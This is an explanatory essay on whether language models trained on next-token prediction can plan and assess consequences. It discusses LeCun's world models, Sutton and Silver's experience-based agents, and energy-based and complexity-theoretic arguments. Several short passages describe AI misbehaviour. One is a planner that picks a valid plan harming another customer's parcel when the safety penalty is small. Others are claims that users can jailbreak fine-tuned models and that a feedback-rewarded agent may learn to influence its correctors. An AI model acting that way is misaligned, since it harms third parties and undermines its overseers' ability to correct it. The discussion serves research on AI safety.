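# Can language models trained on next-token prediction learn to plan and assess consequences?

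## Next-token prediction and what planning requires

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models, and people increasingly use such systems as agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. Developers build these models by first training a neural network to predict the next piece of existing text. Computer scientists disagree on whether the resulting systems can plan or foresee the effects of their actions. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) describes a small but growing belief that such a model is only a gifted improviser, whereas people imagine, revise and abandon plans in their heads before they act.

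### One token at a time

Language models read and write text in tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks, drawn from a fixed vocabulary. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six open models, and the five larger ones have a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens. One run of the network, called a forward pass, takes the text so far and produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

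These single-step probabilities fix the probability of a whole text. By the chain rule of probability,

P(x1, x2, …, xn) = P(x1) × P(x2 | x1) × … × P(xn | x1, …, xn−1),

where x1 to xn are the tokens and the bar means "given". Suppose that after "The truck drives to" a model gives "London" a probability of 0.6, and that after "The truck drives to London" it gives a full stop 0.5. The two-token continuation then has a probability of 0.3. As Bachmann and Nagarajan point out, the rule holds for every distribution over sequences, so the one-token format excludes no kind of text, correct solutions to planning problems included. But the rule puts no limit on how hard a single factor is to compute. If a text consists of a problem and then its solution, the right first word of the solution may depend on how the solution has to end, and the network must rate that word before any later one exists.

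Training fits the network's probabilities to a body of text. At each position, the network receives the true earlier tokens, even where it would have predicted different ones, and assigns probabilities to the next token. Giving it the true tokens in this way is called teacher forcing. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that comes next. If that token is "London", the loss is about 0.5 when the network gave it a probability of 0.6, and 4.6 when the probability was 0.01. An optimiser then adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the total loss.

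In use there is no true text to feed in, so the program samples a token from the model's probabilities, appends it and runs the network again on the longer text. This loop is called autoregressive generation. A wrong guess at one token during training doesn't change later inputs, because they come from the training text, but during generation the wrong token becomes part of the input for every later prediction. *Thinking into the Future* (2026), a paper on training models to look ahead, describes the difference between the two procedures as a discrepancy between training and inference. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) points to another mismatch, since training scores every token but someone who wants an answer may care only about the last one.

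Bachmann and Nagarajan distinguish generation from teacher forcing, two procedures that critics often conflate. One criticism of generation is that small errors may accumulate over a long answer. A criticism of teacher forcing is that it may fail to produce an accurate predictor at all. A program that checks each step and backtracks could repair accumulated errors, but it can't help if the network never learned which step is right.

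### From base model to agent

Pretraining, which is next-token prediction on a very large corpus, takes up most of the computing used in training. The largest K2-Horizon model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific papers. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports 32 and 33 trillion for the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, gives an example with the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was". A base model named George W. Bush and then continued with the governor of Florida and an Arizona senator. A model with further training named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

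Developers usually continue training with the same objective on more selective text, a stage they call mid-training. At this stage the K2 Team trained its K2-Horizon flagship on another 1.9 trillion tokens, including long documents, worked reasoning and records of agents carrying out tasks. Supervised fine-tuning also uses the next-token loss, applied to the answers in demonstrations of good answers. Reinforcement learning changes the objective from resemblance to a given text to success. The model writes its own answers, a scorer rates each one, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. The scorer may be a second network that has learned people's preferences, or a verifier, such as a program that runs tests on code. The K2 Team trained five specialised copies of its flagship by reinforcement learning, each acting in an environment such as a search engine or a simulated user,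 and then merged their weights into one model.

This last kind of training produces reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Each token adds another forward pass and becomes input to the next, so intermediate results need not all fit inside a single pass. Tools also let the model act outside its own text. The model writes a command, a separate program executes it, and the output becomes part of the model's input, so the model can base its next action on the result of the last.

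"Autoregressively trained" may therefore refer to the base model alone or to the product of the whole pipeline, which still generates its text token by token. Much of the dispute over planning depends on which one a writer means. The failure of a network trained only with teacher forcing tells us little about a reasoning model with tools, and a reasoning model's success doesn't show that next-token prediction produced it. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) gives a small example in which a network trained from scratch to tell whether a string of 50 bits has an odd or even number of ones did better when reinforcement learning followed next-token prediction than with prediction alone.

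The later stages of training now use a noticeable share of the computing. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, document every stage of an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The initial pretraining of the 32-billion-parameter version ran for 9.5 days on 512 GPUs, the chips used for training, and 35 days on 1,024, or about 40,700 GPU-days in total. Lambert puts the extended reinforcement learning run for Olmo 3.1 at about 28 days on 224 GPUs, or 6,300 GPU-days, roughly 15 percent as much. In experiments with much smaller models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share of computing to devote to reinforcement learning rose with model size, from about 20 percent at 50 million parameters to 28 percent at 680 million. The Olmo family also helps separate the effects of the stages, since it includes a model that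 writes out its reasoning, one that answers directly, and one that goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

Even a base model's training can be more complicated than the phrase "next-token prediction" suggests. About 10 trillion of K2-Horizon's training tokens are synthetic, and nearly 17 percent of its corpus is worked problems with explicit reasoning. OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-OSS-120B wrote roughly another 0.9 trillion tokens of texts about planning, with timelines, risks and resource budgets. A model that learns to predict such text is imitating a system that was itself trained with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V4's training also includes an objective for predicting several tokens ahead.

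### A planning problem small enough to solve by hand

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2026) defines automated planning as finding a sequence of actions that transforms an initial state into a goal state. Steven LaValle's textbook *Planning Algorithms* (section *Problem Formulation*) lists the parts of a planning problem: a set of states, the actions available in each state, a transition function f(x, u) that gives the state following action u in state x, an initial state, and a set of goal states. Finding the sequence of actions, given these parts, is called search.

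A version of the delivery example that Corrêa and colleagues use shows all the parts. A truck and a package are in Paris, and the package should be in London. The truck can be in either city and the package in either city or in the truck, which makes six states. There are three actions. "Load" works when truck and package are in the same city, "unload" when the package is in the truck, and "drive" always. Search follows the transition rule outward from the start:

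| State (truck; package) | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Paris; Paris | load | Paris; in truck |
| Paris; Paris | drive | London; Paris |
| Paris; in truck | unload | Paris; Paris (a repeat) |
| Paris; in truck | drive | London; in truck |
| London; Paris | drive | Paris; Paris (a repeat) |
| London; in truck | drive | Paris; in truck (a repeat) |
| London; in truck | unload | London; London (goal) |

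Tracing the actions back from the goal gives the plan: load, drive, unload. At the start, "drive" looks at least as promising as "load" because it takes the truck to the destination city, and only the later rows show that the truck can then do nothing but drive back. Six states are few enough to write down, but one truck with ten cities and ten packages has 10 × 11^10 states, about 259 billion, so a planner needs a way to ignore nearly all of them.

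A language model that answers this problem with "load, drive, unload" may have worked through the transitions, or it may have reproduced a sequence common in text about deliveries. Both would produce the same answer, so a correct plan for a familiar problem is weak evidence of planning.

### Foreseeing what an action does

Search is only as good as the predictions it uses. In *Automated Planning and Acting*, Ghallab, Nau and Traverso say that an agent has to deliberate on several questions, including what will happen if it performs an action. Assessing consequences means answering that question and then judging the predicted state before acting. The AI researcher Yann LeCun defines a world model as a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the next state (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026).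 In the delivery example, the transition rule is the world model.

Suppose now that the truck has fuel for only one crossing and cannot get more. If the driver leaves Paris without the package, no sequence of actions can bring the truck and the package together again. With fuel to spare, the driver could go back for the package and finish the job in five actions instead of three. Predicting that the truck will be in London is equally easy in both cases, but judging whether to leave is harder because it depends on what will still be possible afterwards. An agent that acts, observes and corrects itself can recover from the mistake if it has spare fuel, but with fuel for only one crossing it discovers the mistake too late to fix it.

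A plan can also reach its goal but do harm on the way. Suppose the truck is full with another customer's parcel, and a fourth action, "discard", throws that parcel into the Seine. "Discard, load, drive, unload" is then a valid plan, because the goal covers only the package. To reject it, the planner has to judge the outcome by something outside the stated goal. High scores on planning puzzles therefore don't prove that a model can assess consequences.

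### Open-ended problems

The delivery problem gives the planner everything it needs. According to *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026), classical planning assumes that only the planner's actions change anything, that actions have predictable outcomes, that the whole state is observable, and that states are discrete. (PDDL is a formal language for describing such problems.) LaValle's chapter *Discrete Planning* likewise assumes complete and predictable models. Strikes disrupt real deliveries, and packages go missing from depots. This uncertainty makes the problem harder, but the dispatcher still knows what counts as a delivered package.

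A problem is open-ended when the goal, the possible actions or the test of success is not fully specified in advance. If the dispatcher's goal changes from "the package is in London" to "keep this customer", no definite set of states counts as the goal. There is no fixed list of actions either, since the dispatcher might send a replacement from a London warehouse, offer a refund or redesign the service. Looking inside the truck no longer shows whether the plan succeeded, and a customer who leaves next year may do so for unrelated reasons. Founding a company and choosing a line of research are open-ended in the same ways. The lack of a definite test makes this kind of planning harder to train as well as to measure, because a verifier needs a definite criterion to check.

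### Three senses of "can"

In a weak sense, a language model *can* plan if some setting of its parameters would represent that ability. The chain rule of probability supports this for next-token predictors in general, provided they have enough memory and computation, but it does not settle what a particular network can do in one forward pass. The largest K2-Horizon model, for example, runs every forward pass through the same 61 layers, whether the next token is a comma or the first step of a long plan. Bachmann and Nagarajan cite theoretical work by Merrill and Sabharwal and by Feng and colleagues in which writing a chain of thought increases what a transformer, the standard network design for language models, can express.

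A stronger reading is that training would find such a setting of the parameters. A solution may exist that training with a given objective and dataset cannot find, and Bachmann and Nagarajan worry that teacher forcing can cause this. A still stronger reading is that the trained model shows the ability reliably enough to depend on, including on new problems and when the names in a problem are changed. Even a model that rates the right action highly at every step may ruin a long plan with one mistake.

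If a model regularly solves new planning problems, its network can represent that ability and its training produced it, although the result doesn't show which stage of training was responsible. Failure is much weaker evidence that a network can't represent the ability or that training can't produce it, because a model that plans badly may have had the wrong training or too few tokens in which to think. A proof that some network could plan also doesn't show that an existing model will plan reliably.

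Researchers are divided among three positions. LeCun would replace language models with world models that learn from video, sensors and other data besides text. Others think prediction is enough, because predicting text well already requires some planning. Although it is mostly about other training methods, the survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) reports evidence that models trained only to predict the next token plan ahead internally. A third group would keep the language model and add search, checkers and reinforcement learning to supply what prediction leaves out.

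## The case for replacing language models with world models and learning from experience

Some of the earliest evidence that language models answer without planning ahead came from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), Bubeck, Chandrasekaran, Eldan and colleagues at Microsoft asked an early version for 7 × 4 + 8 × 8, and it answered 88 instead of 92. On 100 problems of this form with numbers from 0 to 9, it got 58 right. When they asked for a poem whose last line reverses the words of the first and still makes sense, GPT-4 wrote a fluent first line that became nonsense when reversed. Bubeck and colleagues attributed these failures to next-word prediction, which gives a model no place to work through intermediate steps before it answers and no way to go back and revise.

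Their own follow-up weakens that diagnosis. When they had GPT-4 write out its steps, it got every sum right with numbers up to 40 and about 90 percent right with numbers up to 200. It was still producing one token at a time, so its earlier arithmetic errors came mostly from a lack of room for intermediate results.

More recent critics object to the training itself. LeCun argues that predicting text doesn't teach a system what its actions will do. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argues that imitating text gives a system no goal and no feedback from the world.

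### LeCun's planning loop

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to found AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion to build world models. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes an agent that chooses its actions as follows:

1. An encoder turns an observation x, such as a camera image, into a representation of the current state, s0 = Enc(x).
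2. A module called the actor proposes a sequence of actions, a0 to aT−1.
3. The world model predicts the state that follows each action, st+1 = Pred(st, at), and uses each prediction as the starting point for the next.
4. A cost module gives every predicted state a number, C(st), and adds the numbers up.
5. The actor changes the sequence to lower the total, and steps 3 and 4 run again until it finds a cheap one.
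6. The agent carries out the first action, or the first few, observes the result and starts over.

Steps 2 to 5 solve a minimisation problem:

a* = argmin over a0, …, aT−1 of C(s1) + C(s2) + … + C(sT).

Engineers have long controlled machines this way, which they call model-predictive control. But in LeCun's version, the agent learns the world model and part of the cost function from data.

In the delivery example, suppose each predicted state costs 1 unless the package is in London, where the cost is 0. "Load, drive, unload" then costs 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, and every other sequence of three actions costs 3. The planner rejects "drive" as a first action because of what happens two steps later. If it looked only two steps ahead, every sequence would cost 2, and it would have no basis for choosing "load" over "drive". LeCun therefore adds a critic, a trained network that estimates future costs, so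 the agent doesn't have to simulate everything to the end.

A language model, by contrast, writes "load" if "load" is a probable continuation, and sampling never compares the total costs of different plans. LeCun also objects that each token gets the same amount of computation. He argued in Shaastra's *The future of AI is not LLMs* (2024) that reasoning takes more steps on harder problems because it searches among possible answers. He regards a longer chain of thought as an inefficient workaround, since people reason internally and not in words. But the way people reason is weak evidence about what a machine needs.

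LeCun's own design also includes a way to act without searching. After the planner has found good action sequences, a second network learns to reproduce them and can then choose an action in a single pass. He compares the two modes to Daniel Kahneman's fast "System 1" and slow "System 2". A network that never searches could therefore act well in situations its training covered. LeCun's case against language models depends on new situations, for which nobody has supplied good answers to imitate.

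### Why predict an abstract state?

The obvious way to train a world model on video is to have it predict the next image. LeCun spent about ten years trying this and mostly failed. In *World Models* (2026), a talk at ETH Zürich, he imagined a camera panning slowly across the lecture hall. A good model could predict more seats and perhaps a window, but not the faces of the people sitting there. A language model can give every token in its vocabulary a probability, but nobody knows how to do the same for every possible video frame. A network that must make a single prediction produces a blurry average of the possible frames.

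LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One encoder represents the present observation, another represents a later one, and a predictor estimates the later representation from the earlier one. The encoders can leave out unpredictable details, such as the leaves on roadside trees. When several futures are plausible, such as the car ahead turning left or right at a fork, an extra variable distinguishes them.

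The difficulty is that the network can cheat. If the encoder gives every image the same representation, prediction is perfect and useless, a failure that researchers call collapse. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, a paper that LeCun co-wrote, prevent it with a loss of two terms:

L = ‖ẑt+1 − zt+1‖² + λ · R(Z).

The first term is the squared distance between the predicted representation ẑ and the actual one z. The second term, R, grows as the representations Z of many images depart from a bell-shaped distribution that spreads evenly in all directions, so identical representations would make R large.

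This is a strong argument against predicting pixels, but it doesn't carry over to text, where LeCun says next-token prediction works amazingly well. He argues that text is still too narrow a source by comparing quantities of data. A language model trains on about 30 trillion tokens of roughly three bytes each, or about 10^14 bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and about two million optic nerve fibres each carry a byte per second, which also comes to about 10^14 bytes. But most of those visual bytes are detail that a JEPA is meant to throw away. LeCun replies that redundancy helps this kind of learning. That may be true, but then the byte count no longer measures how much can be learned from each source about the effects of actions.

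### Safety limits as costs

LeCun would also put safety in the cost function. Part of it, the intrinsic cost, is hard-wired, and he wants neither learning nor outsiders to be able to change it, so that the agent's behaviour can't drift. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) lists violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints among these costs. At ETH, LeCun said that developers can make a language model safe only by fine-tuning it, and that users can always find a way around this. He said his system couldn't be jailbroken because every action would have to satisfy the guardrails.

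Whether this works depends on how the limits enter the calculation. If a limit is only a penalty added to a plan's score, other terms can outweigh it. Suppose the truck is full with another customer's parcel and the planner looks four steps ahead, preferring lower scores. Leaving the package in Paris scores 4. "Discard, load, drive, unload" scores 3, plus a penalty in each of four states for the parcel in the river. With a penalty of 10, the plan scores 43 and the planner rejects it. With a penalty of 0.1, it scores 3.4 and the planner chooses it, even though the other customer's parcel ends up in the Seine. The Chinese-language financial news site 鉅亨網 reports a stricter version from a 2026 interview, in which the system rejects every plan that breaks a safety constraint before comparing the others.

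Even the strict version protects only against harms that someone has specified and the world model foresees. LeCun acknowledges both problems in the same report but says that engineers could find and test for such faults. A contributor to a LessWrong discussion, *Yann LeCun, A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, instead expects hard-wired cost terms such as human pain to lead to catastrophe in a sufficiently advanced system. The worry is that a written cost function never captures everything its designers care about, and that a capable planner will find what it leaves out. Still, LeCun's design makes the agent check the predicted outcome against the limits before it acts, a step that sampling from a language model doesn't include.

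### LeCun's position in 2026

According to 鉅亨網, LeCun believes that language models lack two abilities and that tools, retrieved documents or self-criticism can't add them. The first is predicting the consequences of actions. A person about to cross a road simulates what the cars will do, whereas a language model, in his view, repeats what people have written about such situations. In his example, several models were asked about going to a car wash 100 metres away and advised walking because the distance was short, even though the car has to be there. The second is planning by search. LeCun says that a chain of thought selects the text that sounds most like a good plan, without working out how the world would change if someone carried it out.

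The car-wash answer is a failure to check a plan against its purpose, but people also fall for trick questions, and a few wrong answers can't establish that a system has no model of the world.

In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview in the journal *Daedalus*, LeCun says that there is no search in a "pure" language model. He no longer calls a system pure if it generates many candidate sequences and has a separate network choose the best, as some newer ones do. He also agrees that a system can run programs and check proofs to rate its own output. He and the people who would add search to language models therefore disagree more about whether search will be enough than about what such systems do. In *EP20* (2025), a December 2025 episode of the podcast The Information Bottleneck, he rejected the idea that more synthetic data, hired tutors and new variations on reinforcement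 learning would lead to superintelligence.

LeCun makes an exception for code and mathematics. In an interview (Gamble, *AI for the Real World*), he said language models work well in both because the reasoning consists of manipulating symbols, but that they will never be able to handle everyday matters that need common sense and planning. The exception covers a good deal of planning. Someone who writes out the delivery problem with its actions and rules has turned it into symbols, and working out the result of "drive" is then much like tracing a program. LeCun's objection is stronger when the planner has to know things that nobody wrote down, such as whether the package will fit through the door. 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026) reports that in Seoul on 12 October 2026 he contrasted AI that proves theorems with robots that can't do chores a ten-year-old manages without training.

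LeCun would still use language models. In the division of labour that 鉅亨網 describes, they would handle language, knowledge recall, code, mathematics and paperwork, while a world model would predict outcomes and a third layer would enforce goals and limits.

According to the same report, LeCun forecast that the need for a new paradigm will be obvious to everyone by early 2027. French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs* gives the same date in its summary of his podcast interview with Jacob Effron. He added that recognising the need won't mean having the solution. At Brown University in April, he said that, at the very best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they are on a good path to human-level intelligence. The 2027 forecast is about opinion, so it could come true without any world model outperforming a language model, and LeCun could be right about the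 technology even if opinion hasn't changed by then.

### What JEPA planners have done

LeWorldModel has 15 million parameters and trains on a single GPU in a few hours. Maes and colleagues trained it on recorded images and actions from simulated tasks, without rewards. To plan, the model encodes the current image and an image of the goal, then searches for actions that bring the last predicted representation as close as possible to that of the goal. This objective is simpler than LeCun's sum because it depends only on the final predicted state.

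The researchers tested LeWorldModel on pushing a block into position (Push-T), moving a cube with a robot arm, steering a two-jointed arm and moving between two rooms. 鉅亨網 reports a 96 percent success rate on Push-T. LeWorldModel planned in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, a world model that relies on a large pretrained image encoder. But DINO-WM did slightly better with the cube, and LeWorldModel also did worse than its rivals at moving between rooms, the simplest task.

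Maes and colleagues also looked for signs that the model had learned some physics. Its prediction error jumped when an object teleported but rose much less when an object changed colour. But when they turned its predicted representations back into pictures, the overall scene was right except for details such as the angle of the gripper. An encoder that discards such details may lose information needed for planning.

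*V-JEPA 2* (2025) applied the approach to real robots. A team at Meta trained a model on over a million hours of internet video, then used less than 62 hours of robot video to teach it how actions change the scene. Given images of the goal, the model planned how to pick up and place objects with robot arms in two laboratories, without further training in either. Meta reported success rates of 65 to 80 percent for unfamiliar objects. This supports LeCun's view that a system can learn much about the physical world by watching, with relatively little practice.

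Long plans remain difficult because a JEPA planner feeds each predicted state back in to predict the next, so its errors build up the further ahead it predicts. LeCun has raised the same problem against token-by-token generation. Maes and colleagues limit the damage by carrying out only the first few actions before replanning, and they list short planning horizons as a limitation. *LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, October 2026) improved long-range planning with a model that also learns which actions are worth trying. Success rose from 10.9 percent for earlier JEPA planners to 46.2 percent on tasks with a goal 100 steps away, and from 28.6 to 89.7 percent on tasks that involve contact with objects.

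Planning a hundred small movements is still far from planning a trip abroad, let alone founding a company. LeCun's example is travelling from his New York office to Paris, which nobody could plan as a sequence of muscle movements. A person plans to reach the airport and catch a plane, then works out how to reach the airport, and so on down to pressing the lift button. At ETH, LeCun called this kind of hierarchical planning an unsolved problem. Existing planners also need a picture of the goal, which an open-ended problem doesn't provide. Their results show that the method works for short physical tasks, but not that it would choose a business strategy better than a language model.

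### Sutton and Silver on learning from experience

Sutton's objection to language models would also apply to a better predictor of video. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that intelligence consists in achieving goals, and that predicting the next token isn't a goal in the relevant sense because the prediction has no effect on what comes next. A model trained on text learns what a person would say in a situation, but it doesn't try something, see what happens and change as a result. Sutton said that without such feedback, the training includes actions that people took or described but doesn't define which action is right.

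For example, a model trained on a dispatcher's log can learn that dispatchers usually send the 8 a.m. truck by the motorway. If the coast road would be faster but nobody ever tried it, the model won't discover this even by imitating the log perfectly. An agent with the goal of early delivery could try the coast road, measure the time and prefer it from then on.

Sutton and David Silver, who led the development of the Go program AlphaGo, turned this criticism into a programme in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They expect learning from human data to reach limits, because the best data is nearly used up and can't contain discoveries that people haven't made. The agents they propose would learn over long streams of experience, act through the same interfaces as people or through sensors and machines, and receive rewards from measured results such as exam scores or a user's heart rate.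 The agents would also plan with world models that predict the effects of their actions, and might reason in ways people don't. Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started from about 100,000 formal proofs by people and generated 100 million more by reinforcement learning, using a proof checker to verify them.

LeCun shares Silver and Sutton's interest in world models but wants machines to learn as much as possible by watching, because he considers trial and error in the real world expensive and dangerous. His example is a self-driving car that may need thousands of trials to learn that taking a bend too fast has a bad outcome, which a person can foresee. Silver and Sutton expect an agent to get most of its knowledge from acting and experiencing the consequences. LeCun also fixes the agent's intrinsic cost in advance and has the agent minimise it when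 choosing each action, while Silver and Sutton use rewards mainly for training and would let users' feedback change which measurements make up the reward. A reward that can change is easier to correct, but the agent may learn to influence the people who correct it.

### The direct replies

The most direct answer to LeCun is that text is full of actions and their outcomes. A programmer's terminal log contains a command, the error it caused, a corrected command and the successful result. To predict the error message, a model has to predict the next state from the current state and an action, which is LeCun's definition of a world model. Repair manuals, laboratory notebooks and records of chess games also pair actions with outcomes.

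A record of what people did can mislead about what would happen if someone acted differently. Suppose drivers leave Paris without the package only when a second truck is coming for it. In the log, the package always arrives when a driver leaves without it, so a model that learned this pattern would recommend leaving it behind even when no second truck is coming. Text can correct the error if some document mentions the second truck. Recorded video can mislead in the same way, and Maes and colleagues need recordings that cover enough of what can happen in the environment. The dispute with LeCun is therefore about whether a model predicts correctly when the action or situation differs from those in its data, and the existence of relevant text can't settle that.

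Sutton's description fits a base model much better than a current reasoning model, because reinforcement learning gives the reasoning model a goal and feedback on its own attempts. In the Patel interview, Sutton accepted that finding a proof can be a system's goal in mathematics, but he regards working out the consequences of assumptions as different from learning how the empirical world behaves.

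This reply answers only part of his objection. Developers can reward a correct proof within seconds, but a company's strategy may take years to succeed or fail, and no one can run it a million times. Most deployed models also stop learning when training ends. Such a model can read a note about a failed delivery, but its parameters stay the same until its developer trains it again.

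## The case that predicting text well requires planning

Sutton doesn't count predicting the next token as a goal. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist, thinks the task is far more demanding than it sounds. In a 2023 conversation with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, he described a detective novel in which the detective is about to name the murderer on the last page. Patterns in which words usually go together are enough to predict that a name comes next, but a model has to use the clues to give the right name a high probability. Sutskever also told Dwarkesh Patel that year that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that led to its creation.

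Some text is the product of people's planning. For example, a skilled dispatcher might keep a log of orders for moving ten packages among ten cities. This problem has about 259 billion states, so a model can't have seen most of them in training. If the dispatcher's first order depends on the whole route, a predictor that knows only which orders are common will make mistakes that a predictor able to work out routes would avoid. Training pushes models towards the second kind of predictor because it has a lower loss. The model doesn't need to be given a goal of its own, because the dispatcher's goal has already shaped the text.

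Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, added in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists the product of two large prime numbers, followed by the primes. Its author only had to multiply the primes, but a model that reads from left to right has to factor the product to predict them. A scientist runs an experiment and copies down the result, but someone predicting the results section has to foresee the outcome. This bears on Silver and Sutton's worry that human data limits a system to what people already know, because the skill needed to predict a text can exceed its author's skill.

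The prime number example also shows that the argument implies little about actual models. Yudkowsky doesn't expect a language model to factor large numbers. A network that can't do it will spread its probability over plausible digits, have a high loss on those tokens and improve elsewhere. The argument establishes that perfect prediction would require planning and foresight, and that training rewards steps in that direction. How far a real network gets depends on what it can compute and which solutions training finds.

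### What an exact predictor computes

Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, gave the argument a mathematical form. An energy-based model gives a whole sequence a score R, much as LeCun's cost module rates a whole plan, and turns the scores into probabilities:

P(sequence) = exp(R(sequence)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(R) over every possible sequence. An autoregressive model works one token at a time instead. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) describes it in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning as a policy, whose actions are tokens and whose states are the texts so far.

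The energy-based model looks better suited to planning because it can evaluate the end of a sequence before fixing the beginning. But computing Z directly is infeasible because it requires summing over every possible text, and K2-Horizon's vocabulary allows about 10^540 texts of 100 tokens.

Blondel and colleagues proved that each kind of model has an exact counterpart of the other kind. Let s be the text so far, y a candidate for the next token, and r(s, y) the part of the sequence's score that y contributes. The matching autoregressive model gives y the score

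Q(s, y) = r(s, y) + V(s, y),

where V(s, y) is the value of everything that may follow once y has joined the text:

V(s, y) = ln of the sum, over every possible next token y′, of exp(Q(s + y, y′)).

Here s + y is the longer text, and V is zero when the text is complete. Each Q contains a V, which contains the Qs of the following step, and so on to the end of the text. The next-token probabilities are proportional to exp(Q). Reinforcement learning researchers call this recursion the soft Bellman equation. The ordinary Bellman equation values an action by its immediate reward plus the value of the best continuation, while the soft version adds up all the continuations, with more weight on the better ones.

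A two-token example illustrates the difference. Suppose a text consists of two tokens, each A or B, and the possible texts have probabilities of 0.4 for AA, 0 for AB, 0.3 for BA and 0.3 for BB.

| First token | Possible endings | Sum over endings | Best single ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | AA 0.4, AB 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B | BA 0.3, BB 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

With R set to the logarithm of each text's probability, the soft Bellman equation gives A a score of ln 0.4, or about −0.92, and B a score of ln 0.6, or about −0.51. These scores correspond to probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, which match the shares of texts that begin with A and B, so the predictor has taken every possible continuation into account. Yet a program that always picks the likelier token will choose B and end with a text of probability 0.3, although the likeliest text is AA. A planner looking for the best sequence would use the last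 column and start with A.

So an exact predictor takes possible continuations into account, but choosing its most probable token at each step can still miss the best plan. Sampling from the predictor would produce AA 40 percent of the time, and a search over complete texts would find it every time.

Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, write the equivalence as a sum over complete responses and infer that next-token training is, in effect, training in sequence-level planning. They report, however, that models look only a short way ahead when they start to answer. Their inference about training depends on what one means by planning. In the equation, R measures how probable a text is, so if the four texts are delivery plans and only BB delivers the package, an exact predictor still rates AA highest because people write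 it most often.

There are two ways to make the predictor favour successful plans. The first is to state in the prompt that the plan that follows worked. If only BB works, an exact predictor then gives B a probability of 1 as both the first and second token, which it can do only if it has learned which plans work. The second is reinforcement learning. A common form rewards success but penalises the model for straying from its original probabilities. Its ideal result is an energy-based model that multiplies each text's original probability by exp(reward/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty. If the reward is 3 for BB and 0 for the other plans, and β is 1, the probability of BB rises from 0.3 to about 0.90, and the probability of starting with B rises from 0.6 to 0.94.

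By the equivalence, some next-token predictor samples from those new probabilities directly, without searching as it generates text. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) describes this as compiling "System 2" into "System 1" by training a model that scores whole sequences, then training an autoregressive model to reproduce its choices. LeCun's second network, which learns to repeat the planner's decisions, uses the same idea. An objection to language models therefore has to concern how much computation it takes to find the right token, or whether training teaches a network to do that computation, since the one-token format alone is not a sufficient objection.

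### When the right token is too hard to compute

The value V depends on every possible continuation of the text, and the equivalence theorem puts no limit on how much computation it takes to calculate V. In *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) showed that this calculation can be infeasible even when a finished answer is easy to check.

They considered texts in which a logical formula comes first and values that make it true come second. A small formula of this kind is

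(x or y) and (not x or y) and (not x or not y).

The answer "x false, y true" is quick to check once it is written, but a predictor has to get the value of x right before it writes the value of y. If x were true, the second part of the formula would require y to be true and the third would require it to be false, so x must be false. This is easy to see with two variables, but no known method can work it out efficiently for every formula with thousands. To decide whether "x true" can come next, a predictor has to know whether any solution begins that way.

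An energy-based model can score these texts easily because it only has to check the finished values, but finding a text with a high score is hard. Lin and colleagues say that energy-based models give up efficient sampling. LeCun's planner would have the same difficulty, since minimising a cost function over all sequences of actions can be just as hard as finding values that satisfy a formula. The theorem limits what a model can do with a quick computation for each token, and it gives no advantage to a rival planner that also has to find the answer quickly.

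The proof assumes that NP is not contained in P/poly. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. P/poly is the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time with the help of a stored string of polynomial length for each problem size. Here the string is the network's parameters, so the theorem covers networks that grow with the length of the text, however much data and computing went into training them.

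In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted a different assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which the logic problem 3-SAT needs exponential time. The refutation doesn't affect Lin and colleagues' theorem, because the new algorithms are faster than exponential but not polynomial, and whether P equals NP remains open. A running time of 2^√n, for instance, grows more slowly than any exponential but still comes to about 10^30 steps when n is 10,000. The refutation does undermine any argument that a model would need an exponentially long chain of thought to solve the hardest 3-SAT problems.

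### What written steps add

Many planning tasks are far easier than the hardest logic problems. To find out where a plan leads, an agent only has to apply the plan's actions in order. But a language model cannot always do even this in one forward pass.

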